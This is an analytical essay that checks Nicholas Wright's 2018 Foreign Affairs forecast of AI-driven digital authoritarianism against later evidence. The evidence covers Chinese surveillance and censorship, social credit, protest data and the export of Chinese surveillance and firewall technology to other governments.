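# Nicholas Wright's 2018 forecast of digital authoritarianism, checked against later events

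## What Wright predicted in 2018

Digital authoritarianism is authoritarian rule that depends on digital technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI) that monitors and censors people and predicts their behavior. In July 2018 the neuroscientist Nicholas Wright argued in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* that AI would give authoritarian states a plausible alternative to liberal democracy, the first since the Cold War ended. He wrote that China had begun to build a digital authoritarian state and was exporting its model. He expected the struggle between the two systems to shape the twenty-first century much as the struggle among liberal democracy, fascism and communism had shaped the twentieth.

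Wright began as a doctor. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' profile *Nicholas Wright* lists neurology posts in Oxford and London, brain-imaging research, work on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and more than a decade advising the Pentagon's Joint Staff. His essay reflects this mixed background, relying about as much on the psychology of influence as on technology for its argument.

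### The belief he was arguing against

Wright wrote that most political theorists had believed for decades that only liberal democracy leads to lasting prosperity. In their view, a government had to choose between repressing its people and growing rich. Some repressive countries grew for a time, but they always stagnated eventually.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave this belief its best-known recent form in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). They argued that growth can happen under "extractive" institutions, which a narrow elite runs largely for its own benefit, but that it does not last, because innovation lets new winners emerge and the elite will not allow that. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Why Nations Fail'*, Acemoglu said that most of China's catch-up growth could not continue unless the country began to innovate. Robinson has since become less sure. In *Economic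 History in the era of Chinese Economic Growth* (2024), he still lists the theory among those that may be correct, but he thinks China has probably reached the frontier of innovation in at least some key technologies. He suspects that social science has no framework to explain how it did so under its political system.

Wright was not the first to doubt the old view. The Hoover Institution's *Richer but Not Freer*, written during George W. Bush's presidency, disputed the related belief that growth sooner or later brings democracy. It argued that autocrats had learned to ration "coordination goods": political rights, wider human rights, a free press and access to higher education. Opponents need these to organize, but an economy can mostly grow without them. A study of about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999 found that governments could suppress such goods and still sustain significant growth,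 "except at the highest levels of per capita income."

Wright's argument addresses that exception. Selective repression was an old and well-described practice by 2018, but he added a reason to think it could survive in a rich, technically advanced economy.

### How the argument runs

Wright starts with *selective censorship*, which blocks politically dangerous topics but lets economically useful information through. Censors need to keep opponents from talking to each other without cutting off information that business and science depend on. He expected AI to make this sorting more precise and cheaper, and he cited the Great Firewall, China's internet filtering system, as an early demonstration.

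*Predictive control* means using a person's data to identify likely dissent before it happens, whereas censorship deals with speech after the fact. Wright compared it to the way Amazon and Google target consumers, but thought it would work much better, because an authoritarian government can join data from all of a person's devices to tax returns, medical files, police records, bank statements and camera footage. He later called the reliable official records *ground-truth data*, and explained their value in his chapters of *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2019), a volume he edited. A learning system needs labelled examples, and smartphone data alone does not show who dodges taxes or commits crimes. Official files show this for some people, so the system can learn which habits of phone use go with these behaviours and then make guesses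 about everyone else. Wright's analogy was a Chinese lender, Smart Finance, which reportedly judged creditworthiness from data such as typing speed and battery level. On this view, China's advantage lies in its freedom to combine records. Wright noted that American companies, with their global customers, are not behind in number of users.

The system would also affect people it never flagged. Wright suggested that self-censorship was perhaps the most important disciplinary tool of the Stasi, the East German secret police. He predicted that people who know a machine is scanning for signs of disloyalty, even in acts they are only contemplating, would avoid showing any. Many would also imitate a "responsible" citizen, even in how long they look at parts of a phone screen.

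Wright, a neuroscientist, argued that making people act in a certain way can change what they believe, because people rationalize their own behaviour. He cited Chinese treatment of American prisoners in the Korean War, who had to present positions they did not hold, and salespeople who win a small concession before asking for a large one. In 2019 he added the example of seatbelts, saying that attitudes to them changed once the law made people wear them. This is the most speculative step in his argument. None of his examples involves a whole population adjusting to automated surveillance, and Axios' *Orwellian surveillance is changing us, and it's powered by AI* (2018) reported his view that nobody could yet know how thinking and behaviour would change.

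Wright's last premise was that, with enough information, central authorities could predict market forces and respond to customers quickly and in detail, whereas older planners had issued slow, uniform plans. The essay gives this argument one short paragraph and cites Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, in support. In Ahmed and colleagues, Wright argued more modestly that every Western country mixes markets with some central direction and that AI could shift the balance.

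### The five claims

Wright's points about censorship, prediction, self-censorship and changed belief together support *the control claim*, that AI gives governments a high degree of social control at a reasonable cost and that China is building such a system. *The wealth claim* is that AI offers large, advanced economies a plausible way to make citizens rich without political liberalization. Better planning supports this claim directly, but the claim depends mostly on control being cheap and precise. Wright argues mainly that AI removes the economic penalty for repression, and only secondarily that it makes authoritarian economies more productive.

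If control and wealth can go together, other rulers have a reason to want both. Two of Wright's claims follow from this. *The spread claim* is that China exports its model and like-minded states buy or copy it. *The rivalry claim* is that competition between liberal democracy and digital authoritarianism will define the twenty-first century. *The resilience claim* is that established democracies will probably limit surveillance at home and may even gain strength from having a rival. Wright bases this claim on separate grounds, mainly the influence of existing traditions of liberty.

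### Report, forecast, condition and advice

Much of the essay describes the world of 2018. China had its Great Firewall, had announced a "social credit" scheme for grading citizens' conduct, and was running its most intensive surveillance in Xinjiang. Wright put its internal security budget for the previous year at no less than $196 billion, up 12 percent, and named nine countries that had adopted Chinese methods or equipment. Whether or not he was right about these things, they were not forecasts. The same is true of the second half of the control claim and of nearly all of the spread claim as he worded it in 2018, in the present tense ("Beijing is exporting its model"). The spread claim is a forecast only if it means that the exports would continue and matter, which is how he put it a year later.

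Wright predicted that new technologies "will enable high levels of social control at a reasonable cost." He wrote that AI will allow governments to predict dissent, and that people will censor themselves and imitate good citizens. He also wrote that the struggle between digital authoritarianism and liberal democracy "is set to define" the century, and that liberal democracies are "unlikely to be won over."

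Two of Wright's important claims are conditional. He wrote that Beijing could extend the Xinjiang system to the whole country if it wanted, and that governments would feel no pressure to liberalize if they came to see digital authoritarianism as viable. The first claim is about capability, so the lack of a nationwide system would not refute it.

Wright also urged democracies to limit domestic surveillance rigorously, break up and regulate the technology giants, use aid to stop governments in wavering countries from joining up personal data, and push back against the authoritarian heartland. This advice is separate from the resilience claim, in which he expected democracies to limit surveillance, an expectation he described as "guarded optimism." A democracy that ignored his advice on surveillance would count as evidence against that expectation, but would not show that the advice was wrong.

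Wright's most important hedge was that there was "no guarantee that this kind of digital authoritarianism will work in the long run." He thought the model could start the contest just by being "a plausible model for which some countries can aim." He pointed out that fascism and communism collapsed only after thorough attempts to put them into practice. This is a fair historical point, but it also makes his claim about rivalry hard to refute, because the rivalry could continue even if the Chinese system failed badly. His claim about wealth is similarly hard to refute, because he said only that AI offers a plausible way to become wealthy, not that any country will succeed.

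### What changed by 2019

NSI's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018) summarizes a talk Wright gave that autumn to a Pentagon programme, in which he used China as a hypothetical example of a "selective and predictive" system. By December he had already set out a wider framework in *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order*, a white paper by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues (2018) that became the 2019 volume.

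Wright described three kinds of regime, each turning digital: authoritarian China, democratic America, and a hybrid Russia that holds contested elections under heavy restrictions and manipulates online debate more than it blocks it. He thought the technology favoured the authoritarian kind most, because the big advances in AI since 2012 had been in perception, such as recognizing faces and speech, which surveillance needs. The *swing states* are countries neither solidly democratic nor solidly authoritarian that could move towards either model. In Ahmed and colleagues, he expected that the world would "likely" see competition from the export and copying of digital authoritarian and hybrid regimes. He thought demand might be strong because citizens now buy the smartphones that a modern surveillance system can draw on, whereas the Stasi and the KGB needed large and costly machinery of their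 own.

He was also franker about AI's limits at the time. It handled context poorly and needed huge quantities of labelled data, so any surveillance system would be "only semi-automated for the foreseeable future" and would employ a lot of people. He expected the next five years to be spent mostly on pilots and building datasets. He gave few other near-term timeframes, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms*, Wright (2020) expected surveillance and AI's other existing strengths to dominate its development over the next five to ten years.

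Wright argued that AI mattered even while the technology was immature because it supplied a "story." Authoritarian governments had repeatedly lost the competition to make the citizens of large industrial countries rich, and they needed a concrete reason to believe that this time would be different. The promise of AI could give them one before the technology worked. He added that if China got stuck at a middling level of income anyway, the regime would by then have a powerful apparatus for suppressing the resulting discontent. A ruler might therefore sensibly build the system without believing that it would create wealth, so its spread is weak evidence that it makes anyone rich.

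Wright softened his claim about rivalry slightly. In the essay he wrote of "a new ideological competition," but he told Axios the same month that "It's not a new ideology" and that China was exporting "a system of control." In 2019 he preferred to speak of competing models, and listed military and economic power, old grievances and luck among the other things that decide influence. He had stated flatly in the essay what would define the century, but in the introduction to Ahmed and colleagues this became a question about how the struggle "may" define it. One contributor, James Lewis, doubted even that and listed five factors that would limit the Chinese model's impact.

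### How to score it

The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) complained in *Edge Master Class 2015* that prominent pundits say dramatic things without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Wright's essay has the same defect. He gave no probabilities, dates or thresholds for his claims, and his largest claim runs to the year 2100.

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives older examples of forecasts that are easy and hard to check. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 can be compared with the actual figure. A 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988 is harder to check because the result depends on what counts as reliable. Wright's forecast of "high levels" of control at a "reasonable cost" has the same problem. We can still reach a firm verdict on such a forecast, but only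 if it turns out to be true, or false, on every sensible reading.

The table lists evidence that would bear on each claim. Two of the tests use Wright's more precise statements in Ahmed and colleagues. There he defined "rich" by income per head, excluding Singapore as a tiny city state, and predicted that democracies would be unlikely to allow routine, unrestricted joining of their citizens' data.

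| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Officials use combined records to find and stop dissent earlier or more cheaply than before, well beyond Xinjiang | Records stay in separate systems, predictions are poor, or costs climb as fast as coverage |
| Wealth | China's income per head approaches that of rich democracies without liberalization, and AI demonstrably helps | Growth stalls at middle income, or China has to liberalize to keep growing |
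| Spread | After 2018 more governments adopt Chinese systems or methods and use them for political control | Buyers use the equipment for ordinary policing, or it changes little about how they rule |
| Rivalry | States align, and international bodies divide, over how governments may use data and AI | Trade, territory and military power drive the conflict, and the type of regime matters little |
| Resilience | Established democracies restrict the joining of official and device data, partly in reaction to China | They join such data routinely, or the checks on their security services weaken |

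Outcomes alone will not show whether the predictions in the first three rows were right, because China could grow rich under tight control for reasons unconnected with AI. Wright would then be right about the result but wrong about the mechanism. The difficulty of the forecast also matters. Open Philanthropy recommends comparing a prediction with a naive baseline, such as extending the existing trend. In 2018 Chinese surveillance and exports were already growing, so Wright deserves little credit for predicting more of both. He deserves most credit for the predictions that went beyond the trend: that prediction would become a working tool of control, that the economic penalty for repression would shrink, and that democracies would hold back from using the same tools on their own citizens.

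## Whether AI gave China tight control along with economic growth

Since 2018 China has built much more of the system Wright described, and its officials now use AI at almost every stage from street surveillance to imprisonment. It is much less clear that they can predict dissent, which was the bolder part of Wright's claim about control.

### What China built

In November 2017 a *People's Daily* magazine boasted of 20 million surveillance cameras. China publishes no full count, but outside estimates now generally run to the hundreds of millions, according to *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, funded the report. Its chapter on criminal justice relies on Chinese state media, police announcements and procurement documents. The researchers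 warn that officials and vendors have a motive to inflate what their systems can do, so some of the capabilities described below may be exaggerated.

Shanghai's Pudong district launched a "City Brain" in 2018 and had connected it to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. One town in the district ordered software to detect illegal parking and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. A police newspaper reported that a similar system in Hangzhou recognized a fugitive on the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. In 2025, many police bureaus announced that they had added DeepSeek, a language model from China, often to assess risk and dispatch officers.

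Courts and prisons have since adopted AI too. Shanghai's "206 System" combines police, prosecution and court data and advises on whether to arrest or release a suspect. Two academics with inside access found that it weighs more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history. Fujian's prison administration says it uses DeepSeek to profile inmates from their communications, family background and risk assessments.

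These systems come close to what Wright meant by ground-truth data, but the 206 System and the prison profiles cover people the police have already caught. Predicting who will become a dissident requires combining records about everyone else, and progress on that looks slower. Ryan and colleagues describe combining data across departments and localities as at least as hard as collecting it.

AI now does much of China's censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned material within seconds, but people still handle satire, coded speech, changing rules on what is banned, and minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a feel for the news. Wright's 2019 expectation of a "semi-automated" system was correct, although the researchers expect the human share of the work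 to shrink.

Xinjiang remains the extreme case. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, software that marks some residents as high risk. Early versions misclassified people, and police had orders to follow the software without question. Ryan and colleagues report that the most intrusive methods spread steadily to areas where the Han majority lives, but they also describe overlapping programs whose use of AI varies by region. These programs fall short of the nationwide system that Wright thought Beijing could build if it wanted.

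### The citizen grade that did not arrive

Wright's clearest miss was his expectation that social credit would give every citizen an "integrated grade". *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, published by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, concluded that individuals would not receive a unified score and that the original plan had never included one. Officials were instead compiling digital files on whether people and companies obeyed the law, and had trouble sharing even those. Vincent Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, called the universal score "more bogeyman than reality" and thought people should worry about other surveillance practices instead.

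Some places did grade their residents. One northeastern city of a million people adopted scoring rules in 2019. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a research summary from Stanford's SCCEI, calls it "Meritown." But such local experiments rarely spread or were linked together, according to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* By 2022, MERICS found that the pilots that used points to steer behavior beyond legal requirements had ended or shrunk.

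China's current social credit rules mostly concern commerce. In March 2025 the State Council and the Communist Party jointly issued a guideline with 23 measures, aimed at a unified national market. It still contains no universal score for individuals, according to Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025). In April 2026 the government announced a common framework for rating companies, which Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) presents partly as a way to help small firms borrow. A national social credit law was still a draft in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

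Social credit also adds little to what the state knows, because it consolidates records that agencies already hold, such as permits and administrative penalties. A contributor to the legal forum Verfassungsblog argues that it "does not really expand the scope of government data collection." The absence of a grade is therefore evidence against Wright's picture of a single file on each citizen, but not evidence that China watches people less.

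### Whether facial recognition reduced protest

The best evidence that AI strengthens control comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They collected 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global news database, and 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They picked out the contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies.

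Local governments bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit below the province) rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because a simple comparison between places could make AI look like a cause of protest.

The researchers got around this with the weather. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, thunder or rain affects whether people also come out locally, and no police department controls the weather. The question is then whether protest-friendly weather produces less protest in places that already own more AI:

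unrest = a × (weather) + b × (AI stock) + c × (weather × AI stock) + controls

A negative *c* means that AI dampens the effect of the weather. In the baseline estimate, *a* is about 0.92 and *c* is about −0.23, so one extra standard deviation of police AI cuts the effect by a quarter. The researchers estimate that AI and high-resolution cameras bought together cut it by half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, and neither did AI bought by institutions such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that well-run or high-tech local governments explain the result.

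This evidence supports Wright, but it has limits. The baseline estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size. The amount of AI in each place was not random. News reports are an imperfect record of Chinese protest, although the researchers give reasons to think censorship does not drive the result. They also say they do not credit AI with most of China's political stability. Facial recognition identifies people, which may deter protesters who expect a visit from the police, but the study does not show that anyone predicted what protesters would do.

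### Protest under surveillance

Chinese people still protest often. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 dissent events in 2025, 44 percent more than in 2024. *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) recorded 846 between April and June 2026. Homeowners led 305 of these, increasingly over fees and the conduct of property-management companies.

The 2026 figure was 45 percent lower than a year earlier, but Freedom House thinks much of the drop reflects a censorship campaign that began in February. By its preliminary estimate, protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, halved. The monitor relies partly on social media, so better censorship can lower its count even if protest does not fall. The counts are best treated as a minimum. They show that surveillance has not ended collective action, but not how much there would have been without it.

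For that reason they do not contradict Beraja and colleagues. AI could reduce protest in the prefectures that buy it while unpaid wages and stalled housing projects raise the national total. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) stress that the technology has delivered less than was promised, but they too accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent (*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*).

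The kind of protest also matters, because a dispute over management fees threatens the Communist Party much less than a demand for its removal. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026) states that the party does not tolerate protests that challenge its leadership. A system could therefore permit many local disputes and still protect the party's rule. But some local disputes grow. Freedom House has found at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to a person or animal brought hundreds of people out to protest. In Jiangyou, Sichuan, in August 2025, thousands gathered over the bullying of a teenage girl, and some chanted "give us back democracy." These protests can form within hours of a heavy-handed official response, so a system has little information with which to predict them.

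The protests of November 2022 are the strongest evidence against the claim that AI gave China tight control. After nearly three years of "zero-COVID" lockdowns, people in many cities protested despite living under the heaviest surveillance in the world. Some held up blank sheets of paper, and some criticized the central leadership directly. The government sharply eased the restrictions on December 7, though the protests were probably not the only cause, since the economy was also under strain.

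The police response to the protesters is better evidence for Wright. Ryan and colleagues report that police traced people who had covered their faces and had never dealt with an officer, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. The technology failed to prevent the protests, but it made it very difficult for protesters to stay anonymous afterwards.

### False alarms and missed threats

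Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better engineering will not remove this weakness. A predictive system produces a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the police act. The police will harass many innocent people and provoke a backlash if the threshold is low, but miss real opponents if it is high. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to alternate between low and high thresholds, tightening control at sensitive moments and then loosening it abruptly.

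The problem is severe because organizers are rare. In a hypothetical city of one million people with 100 organizers, a system that detects 99 percent of organizers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 99 organizers and 9,999 other people. About one flagged person in 100 would be an organizer. If the police raised the threshold so that the system wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of other people but detected only 80 percent of organizers, it would still produce about 1,000 false alarms and would miss 20 organizers. Real systems are unlikely to be this accurate at predicting dissent.

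How much these errors hurt a government depends on what it does with the list. Even the first system narrows the search from a million people to about 10,000, which is very useful if the next step is a phone call or a closer look at someone's messages. If the next step is detention, the errors are terrible for the people detained, but a regime may tolerate them, and the orders to police in Xinjiang suggest that China's did. The dilemma is worst for a government when the people wrongly flagged are numerous and can make trouble, as they were under zero-COVID. University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, which summarizes the argument, uses that episode as its illustration, but the fit is imperfect because those controls were meant to detect risk of infection, not disloyalty.

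Fear of surveillance can also control people when the surveillance is inaccurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the belief that the state sees everything a "panopticon bluff", and the bluff can work as long as people believe it. Wright made the same point about self-censorship, but he did not address how people who hide their views also make the state's data less reliable. The abstract of a study on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data in which AI censored less accurately where there had been more repression. The loss of accuracy was larger in a crisis, when people reveal what they really think, and more data did not easily fix it. If citizens imitate the "responsible" citizen as well as Wright expected, predictive control should get worse. Fear and predictive control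 therefore partly work against each other, and fear looks like the stronger of the two.

Somebody also has to act on the alerts. The Journal of Democracy's page on Jie (Jason) Lian lists an October 2026 article arguing that a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. China has an unusual advantage here in its neighborhood committees and local police stations. Carrozza and colleagues point out that these were watching everyday life long before the cameras were installed.

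### The cost of control

China's published accounts show national public security spending of about 1.25 trillion yuan in 2017, which roughly matches Wright's figure of $196 billion, and about 1.44 trillion yuan (a little over $210 billion) in 2022. Spending rose about 16 percent over those five years, while the economy grew by more than 40 percent before adjusting for inflation. On this measure, control became more affordable while coverage expanded, as Wright predicted.

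AI may have contributed to this. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Anhui province reported that an AI system cut the time prosecutors needed to review cases by 50 to 70 percent, though there is reason to doubt official figures of this kind.

The budget also excludes what internet companies spend on censoring their own users, which Chinese law requires them to do at their own expense. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance now sell AI tools that make this cheaper for smaller firms. The budget also doesn't count the harm to people who are wrongly flagged, or to a government that hears less bad news. "Reasonable cost" is a fair description of what the state pays directly, but the size of these other expenses and harms is unknown.

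### Growth without liberalization

China has kept growing without liberalizing. Its output per person rose from about $9,900 in 2018 to about $13,300 in 2024, according to the World Bank. Official growth slowed from 6.7 percent in 2018 to around 5 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, which is still faster than in most rich democracies. But output per person in 2024 was less than a sixth of the American level, and by Wright's measure China is not yet rich. Growth has not stalled at middle income, but that does not come close to settling the argument with Acemoglu and Robinson, whose theory allows for a long period of catching up.

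The evidence that AI helped is narrower. Beraja and colleagues found that facial-recognition companies produced about 10 more software products, or 48.6 percent more, within two years of winning a first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Some of the extra software was for ordinary commercial customers. The companies were also three times as likely to start exporting, and the researchers found no sign that rival firms lost out. In this industry, spending on repression paid for some innovation, whereas Wright needed to show only that repression did not impede it.

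This is only one industry, and an unusually favorable one, because the state was buying what the companies were inventing. Political control affects publishers and social media companies differently. Beraja told MIT News, in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, that the work does not contradict earlier research finding that democratic institutions produce more growth over time.

Little evidence so far supports Wright's idea that AI would improve central planning. City Brains help to manage parking and waste collection, and company ratings may direct credit a little better, but neither amounts to planning an economy. China has also had a property crisis that good foresight should have softened. Freedom House traces it partly to decades of government policy that expanded private home building and encouraged developers to take risks. Indebted firms left homes unfinished after buyers had paid for them,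 and weak consumer spending has since led record numbers of small-business owners to protest. Wright expected the regime to have the means to suppress such anger, and Freedom House found signs of repression, including arrests and violence, in 48 percent of small-business protests since January 2025, up from 39 percent before.

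## Whether other countries bought or copied China's system

Customers in more than 80 countries have bought Chinese surveillance AI, so Wright was right that China exports it. Fewer governments appear to have copied China's way of ruling, and nobody has shown that the purchases made them more repressive. Wright's claim that the system would spread combines buying, copying and greater repression, which often occur separately. A city may buy Chinese cameras to catch car thieves, a government may censor the internet with Canadian equipment, and a ruler may jail opponents without buying anything.

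### Who bought surveillance AI

The economists who studied facial recognition and unrest inside China also compiled a record of sales between countries. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, by sellers in 36 countries to buyers in 136. The economists started from 1,300 sources that the Carnegie Endowment had gathered for a 2019 report, only 313 of which described an actual deal. They then searched company websites and news coverage, and added firms from a financial database.

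China was the largest exporter, with 250 of these deals, but that was only about 15 percent of the total. The United States made 215, and sellers from other countries made more than 70 percent. China did sell to more of the world's 100 largest economies, 83 compared with 57 for the United States.

China also exports many other products, so the researchers compared exports of surveillance AI with exports of other advanced products, such as robots. After accounting for distance and the size of each economy, China was about 12 percentage points more likely to sell a given country surveillance AI than another advanced technology, while other exporters were about 36 points less likely to do so.

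They sorted countries by Polity score, which rates political institutions from −10 to 10. Countries scoring 7 or more count as strong democracies. All others are grouped as "weak democracies and autocracies," which mixes dictatorships with countries where the opposition can win elections. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a country in the lower group than to a strong democracy, over and above any such difference in its other technology exports. The size of this difference is uncertain, with a standard error nearly half as large as the estimate. American exports showed no such difference.

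The average number of deals per country puts this in proportion:

| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as other countries did, partly because they are richer. Even China's deals were split almost equally between strong democracies and other countries, so its many authoritarian customers are not a separate market.

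These figures count announced deals, so they don't show whether anyone installed the systems or what the police did with them. The researchers know the price of only about 5 percent of the deals, and their count includes sales to private companies. Each deal counts equally, so a German firm's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau counts as much as a camera network for a whole city.

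### Purchases in years of unrest

The timing of the purchases gives more evidence about motive. Beraja and colleagues found that when unrest in a weak democracy or autocracy rose by one standard deviation, its chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by about 7 percentage points, or 9 to 10 points after they adjusted for national trends, trade and income. They found no similar rise in the years before or after, in strong democracies, or in purchases of American surveillance AI. But purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern.

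The measure of unrest is loose because it is based on news reports and includes expressions of disapproval and official investigations as well as protests and violence. Even so, a government that only wanted to manage traffic would have little reason to buy in years of unrest, so the timing is good evidence that some buyers want political control.

It is much harder to show that the buyers got what they wanted. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, election quality declined more in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Only one of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers.

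The researchers suggest that the purchases and the decline may both be "joint outcomes" of a regime's move toward tighter control, and they do not conclude that the technology caused the decline. A ruler who is harassing the opposition and buying weapons may well buy cameras too, from any willing seller. One of the researchers' comparisons supports this reading. When these governments bought American surveillance AI during unrest, their elections deteriorated by about as much, although that estimate is less precise.

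### A firewall for sale

Better evidence of copying comes from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet filtering. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leak in September 2025 exposed 572 gibibytes of documents and code from the company and a related laboratory. The digital forensics group InterSecLab found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth government it could not identify. Geedge's products inspect the contents of internet traffic, monitor mobile subscribers in real time, and let clients set different censorship rules for each region.

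Geedge works on similar systems inside China, including in Xinjiang. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) also mentions deployments in the Great Firewall itself. So these governments are buying something close to what China uses at home, which is a stronger example of China exporting its system than the sale of cameras that any manufacturer could have supplied.

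In Myanmar, the leaked files describe Geedge equipment in 26 data centers. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*, the campaign group Justice For Myanmar alleges that 13 telecom providers helped the military government use the equipment to build real-time surveillance of some 33.4 million users. One provider, Frontiir, had received investment from Denmark, Norway and Britain. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance.

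Pakistan's system came from companies in several countries, and China supplied only part of it. The government installed its first national firewall in 2018 with technology from the Canadian company Sandvine, and replaced it in 2023 with a version from the Chinese company Geedge that used American and French components, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). The French company, Thales, says its software only manages licenses and does not help run the firewall. A separate system for intercepting calls and messages relies on German and Emirati suppliers, and Amnesty estimates that it can spy on more than four million people at a time. One journalist told Amnesty that after he published a story on corruption, the authorities questioned people he had spoken to, and that he now goes months without speaking to his family. This is the self-censorship Wright described.

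The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) reports that Geedge gave the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar abilities they had lacked. But Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* points out that all four named clients already had long records of surveillance and censorship. Jamestown argues that buyers will come to resemble China more, because software updates can give them features that Chinese authorities tested first. That is plausible, and it would make a single purchase more important than it looks. So far, though, the leak mainly shows governments that already censored the internet getting better at it. It supports Wright's forecast on selective censorship but does not show that any foreign government can predict dissent.

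### African cities and a Venezuelan agreement

African governments have bought Chinese camera networks on a large scale. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research center, found that the 11 countries it examined had spent at least $2 billion on "smart city" surveillance, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports that Nigeria accounted for more than $470 million of this. Jevans Nyabiage wrote in the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries.

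Sellers market these systems as a way to reduce crime, but Wairagala Wakabi, a co-editor of the study, said in an interview with Inter Press Service, *AI* (2026), that governments use them "to monitor dissent and consolidate state control." The spending figures don't show how common this is, because a network that can help police find a stolen car can also help them identify a protester, at the same cost.

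Venezuela has bought Chinese equipment for two decades. In July 2025 its government signed a memorandum with iFlytek, a Chinese company that supplies language models for censorship and courts in China. Infobae's *Un informe reveló cómo Venezuela busca sumar inteligencia artificial china* (2026) describes this as Venezuela's first known agreement to acquire Chinese AI rather than hardware alone. ANKASAM's *China-Venezuela Artificial Intelligence Partnership* lists health care, education and agriculture as the fields iFlytek will work in. But officials have said they intend to add Chinese AI to the country's surveillance, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Warning signals* (2026). The institute acknowledges that no public evidence yet shows Chinese AI operating there, according to Cyber Daily's *Venezuela could become test case for Chinese AI surveillance, report warns*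 (2026).

The older equipment works. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in March 2026 that Venezuela's surveillance infrastructure was still fully operational after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January. The infrastructure includes a "homeland" system. Stanford's *Getting Ahead of Digital Repression* discusses this system among Chinese-supplied tools for combining data and rewarding or punishing behavior. Of these exports, it comes closest to Wright's idea of joining up official records.

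Delcy Rodríguez, who negotiated the iFlytek memorandum as vice president, is now acting president with American backing. ASPI sees no sign that she has dropped the plan. She may still do so, because Venezuela is moving away from China in other ways. In August it agreed to transfer oil fields run mainly by Chinese and Russian companies to American control, according to the Institute for Security and Development Policy's *The U.S.-Venezuela Oil Deal*. Wright pictured swing states moving toward one model or the other, but Venezuela has moved toward Washington while keeping the surveillance system it built with China.

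### The nine countries Wright named

If Chinese systems reliably entrenched rulers, the governments of the nine countries that Wright listed should have become harder to remove.

| Country | What Wright reported | What happened politically |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Great Firewall approach to the internet | The opposition came first in the 2023 election, but a Senate chosen by the military blocked its leader from becoming prime minister |
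| Vietnam | Great Firewall approach to the internet | The Communist Party still rules alone |
| Sri Lanka | Chinese experts' help for censors | Protests drove out the president in 2022, and an opposition candidate won the presidency in 2024 |
| Ethiopia | Surveillance or censorship equipment | A new prime minister freed political prisoners in 2018, but civil war broke out in 2020 |
| Iran | Surveillance or censorship equipment | Security forces killed hundreds of protesters in 2019 and again in 2022 |
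| Russia | Surveillance or censorship equipment | The government criminalized criticism of its war in Ukraine in 2022 |
| Zambia | Surveillance or censorship equipment | The president lost the 2021 election and left office |
| Zimbabwe | Surveillance or censorship equipment | The ruling party won disputed elections in 2018 and 2023 |
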